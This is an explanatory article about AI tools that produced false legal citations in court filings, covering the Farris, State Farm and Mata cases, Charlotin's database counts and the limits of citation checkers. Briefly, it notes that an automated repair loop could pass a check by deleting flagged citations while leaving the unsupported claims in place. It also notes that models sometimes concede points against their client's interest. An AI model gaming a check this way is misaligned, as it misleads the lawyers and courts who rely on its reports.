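The court ordered Howe to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority and to explain how he had checked his citations. He replied that a staff member had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft, and that he had spent six hours adding to it. They had prepared the reply brief the same way. The opinion does not mention anyone comparing a quotation with its source, and Howe admitted that he had not adequately reviewed or verified the draft. Anyone who opened *Washington* would have seen both errors about it.

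The judges held that a lawyer must verify every citation whatever tool produced it, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They cited the audit by Magesh and colleagues in support. Howe's authorities were real, but the judges found that this did not excuse him and that he fell short of his duties by leaving staff to supervise the software. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal.

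The opinion doesn't record what CoCounsel searched for or found, so it is unclear whether retrieval failed. The search may have returned *Washington* and the model may have misread it, or the software may have written the passage from the uploaded documents and its training without opening the case. The court had no reason to find out, since Howe's duty was the same either way.

### A check that the lawyer thought had happened

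In a California insurance case, a lawyer misunderstood what the software did. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga's home in Carson burned in 2020, and a storm damaged it again during the repairs. She sued her contractor and her insurer, State Farm, among others. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, which draws on the court filings, reports that her lawyers told the court on 7 August 2026 that they could not find cases cited in State Farm's motions.

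Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, reviewed the motions and confirmed that seven of the cited cases did not exist. The false citations appeared in eight filings. She also found wrong case names, and quotations that were not in the cases cited for them. Robinson had used Irys, a legal AI platform. She told the court she had wrongly believed that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that an internal check covered the citations. Her co-counsel, Kenneth Katel, who led the defence, said he hadn't known that she used AI.

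The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* (2026). A judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99. A sanction of $1,000 would have required a notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

These filings are not evidence about Westlaw's retrieval, because Westlaw wasn't involved, and they may not be evidence about Irys's either. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa) cites the product's current documentation, which describes a case search that uses CourtListener, a free public database, and a separate "Cite Check" function that confirms whether a citation exists. Nobody has established which functions Robinson had or used. If she asked only for a draft, the system may have answered from the model's memory while she assumed it was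 searching. If it did search and still invented seven cases, that would be a much more serious fault in the product.

Better search or a model that reads cases more accurately could reduce errors like Howe's, but neither would have helped Robinson if her tool ran no search at all. To help her, the software would have needed to show on each draft which database it had searched and which citations it had checked.

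### How a decision enters Charlotin's database

*Farris* is one of more than 2,000 decisions in Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database includes a decision if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin also includes, at his discretion, some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. At least one early entry, from Manchester, rests on a press report of a case that may have had no formal decision.

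The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the decisions, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting them.

The database can't include every such filing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, points out that a court may not notice a false citation, may notice it without mentioning it, or may mention it in a decision that never appears on Westlaw. Opponents may also withdraw or settle before a judge writes anything.

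Charlotin's database grew from 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October, or about five a day. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. The October figure comes from Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data and analysed a download of the database. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges.

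A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had downloaded 160 American entries for self-represented people and 117 for lawyers for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Both groups grew about fivefold over that year. She removed three of the lawyer entries and looked up the firms behind the other 114. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 90% were solo practices or firms with at most 25 lawyers. This figure doesn't account for how many court filings small firms make, so it doesn't show that they are more careless.

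An entry may record a warning rather than a punishment. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction marked in 116 of the 587 entries for lawyers.

For most entries, nobody knows which tool the filer used:

| AI tool recorded, American entries involving lawyers, October 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| Named | 117 |
| – ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
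| – a product sold to lawyers | roughly 30–40 |
| – Claude | 14 |

The last three rows can overlap, because some filers used several tools. Pfefferkorn found a named tool in 34 of her 114 cases (30%), compared with 20% here, so the information about tools is no better in the larger database.

A named tool may also not be the one that made the mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief and had not been forthcoming about it. She named two legal research products among her sources, according to Vaquill AI, but the court didn't determine which source had produced the errors. In a California case, Thomson Reuters (2025), which has an interest in clearing its own products, investigated a brief with numerous false citations and said it had found no evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw was the source.

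### Why the count gives no error rate

It is tempting to compare the 57 entries for ChatGPT with the 30 to 40 for legal products and conclude that retrieval makes lawyers safer. The comparison fails because each count is the product of four numbers:

entries naming a tool = *N* · *e* · *d* · *k*

Only the product *N* × *e* × *d* × *k* is known, where *N* is the number of filings that lawyers prepared with the tool, *e* is the share of those that contained a false statement when filed, *d* is the chance that such a filing leads to a decision in the database, and *k* is the chance that the entry names the tool.

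Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers had prepared 20,000 filings with ChatGPT and 5,000 with legal products. With 35 entries, the legal products would have one per 143 filings, compared with one per 351 for ChatGPT, and would look more than twice as bad. If the two totals were swapped, ChatGPT would look more than six times as bad. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* reports that nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI in legal research, but that percentage doesn't show how many filings they prepared with each tool.

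Even the true values of *N* wouldn't be enough, because *d* probably differs between the tools. An opponent who searches for an invented case and finds nothing has strong grounds for suspicion within minutes, but *Washington* is a real decision, and the opponent has to read it to learn that the brief reports the opposite outcome. If retrieval replaces invented cases with misdescribed ones, it could lower the number of entries without lowering the number of errors. The value of *k* may differ too, since a lawyer has more reason to name a respected research product than a free chatbot.

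The value of *e* depends on the lawyer as well as the tool, so a careful firm with a poor tool may file fewer false statements than a careless firm with a good one. The growth in entries may reflect wider use of AI or more suspicious judges, so it doesn't show that the tools are getting worse.

An experiment can count all the citations a model produces and so calculate an error rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, checked more than 8,000 citations that free ChatGPT models produced from about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. The experiment covered only raw drafts from one company's chatbots, and its rate per citation can't be compared with the audit of commercial tools, which measured the share of answers that contained a hallucination.

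Court records can establish that a certain kind of failure happens. *Farris* alone disproves any claim that a Westlaw product can't produce a false quotation.

### What an automatic check can catch

Software can catch some of these errors before a lawyer files the brief. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes two free tools from Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. Citation Lookup takes one citation and opens the case it points to. A version for developers takes a whole brief, compares its citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it can't find.

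Such a lookup answers only the first of three questions. Does the case exist? Does it contain the quoted words? Does it support the argument? The errors described so far fail at different points:

| Error | Case exists | Quoted words are there | Case supports the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm's seven invented cases | **No** | – | – |
| The quotation from *Washington* in *Farris* | Yes | **No** | **No** |
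| The statement that *Washington* reversed the increase | Yes | No quotation to check | **No** |
| Westlaw's answer about *Bragg*, which attributed the defendant's words to the court | Yes | Nearly word for word | **No** |

Looking up the citations would have flagged Robinson's seven cases but not Howe's two. Checking quotations requires the full text of the opinion and a simple comparison of words. Thomson Reuters says its checker, Quick Check, identified all the erroneous quotations in the California brief the company investigated. A similar check would probably have caught the false quotations in *Farris*. But if Howe had then removed only the quotation marks, the brief would have passed the check while still misstating both holdings.

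According to Vaquill AI, lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* removed fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. The judge refused to treat this as a correction and called it a coverup. An automatic repair loop that stops once every citation passes a lookup could also leave unsupported statements in place, because deleting a flagged citation is the easiest way to pass.

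The lookup can also be wrong about whether a case exists. After the judge in *Mata* attached the invented *Varghese* decision to a court document, both Westlaw and Lexis initially added its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the text was removed within a few days. More commonly, a lookup misses a real case. Many opinions are available only through paid services, so a free tool may flag a real case as unknown. People representing themselves are the largest group in Charlotin's American entries, and many can't afford to check a case on Westlaw.

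Judging whether a case supports an argument takes a reader, and Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model could be that reader. They inserted errors into excerpts from federal appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and added some statements about cases that a language model had written. GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web before deciding whether each citation was sound:

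| Kind of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% |
| Citation leads to a case with a different name | 97.1% |
| Quotation isn't word for word | 82.6% |
| Case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

The score for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page breaks. The 84% is encouraging, but the checker still missed about one misrepresented case in six, and errors that researchers insert may be easier to spot than those a model makes while drafting. The figures also leave out false alarms. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of sound citations, a brief with 40 of them would produce two needless warnings, and a busy lawyer might start to ignore the warnings. However, GPT-5 also found more than ten real mistakes by the original lawyers, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume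 276.

A brief can pass all three checks and still rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned. Lawyers catch this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Hicks also points to tests in which strong models conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. Citation checks wouldn't catch these concessions, because the damaging sentence may not cite anything.
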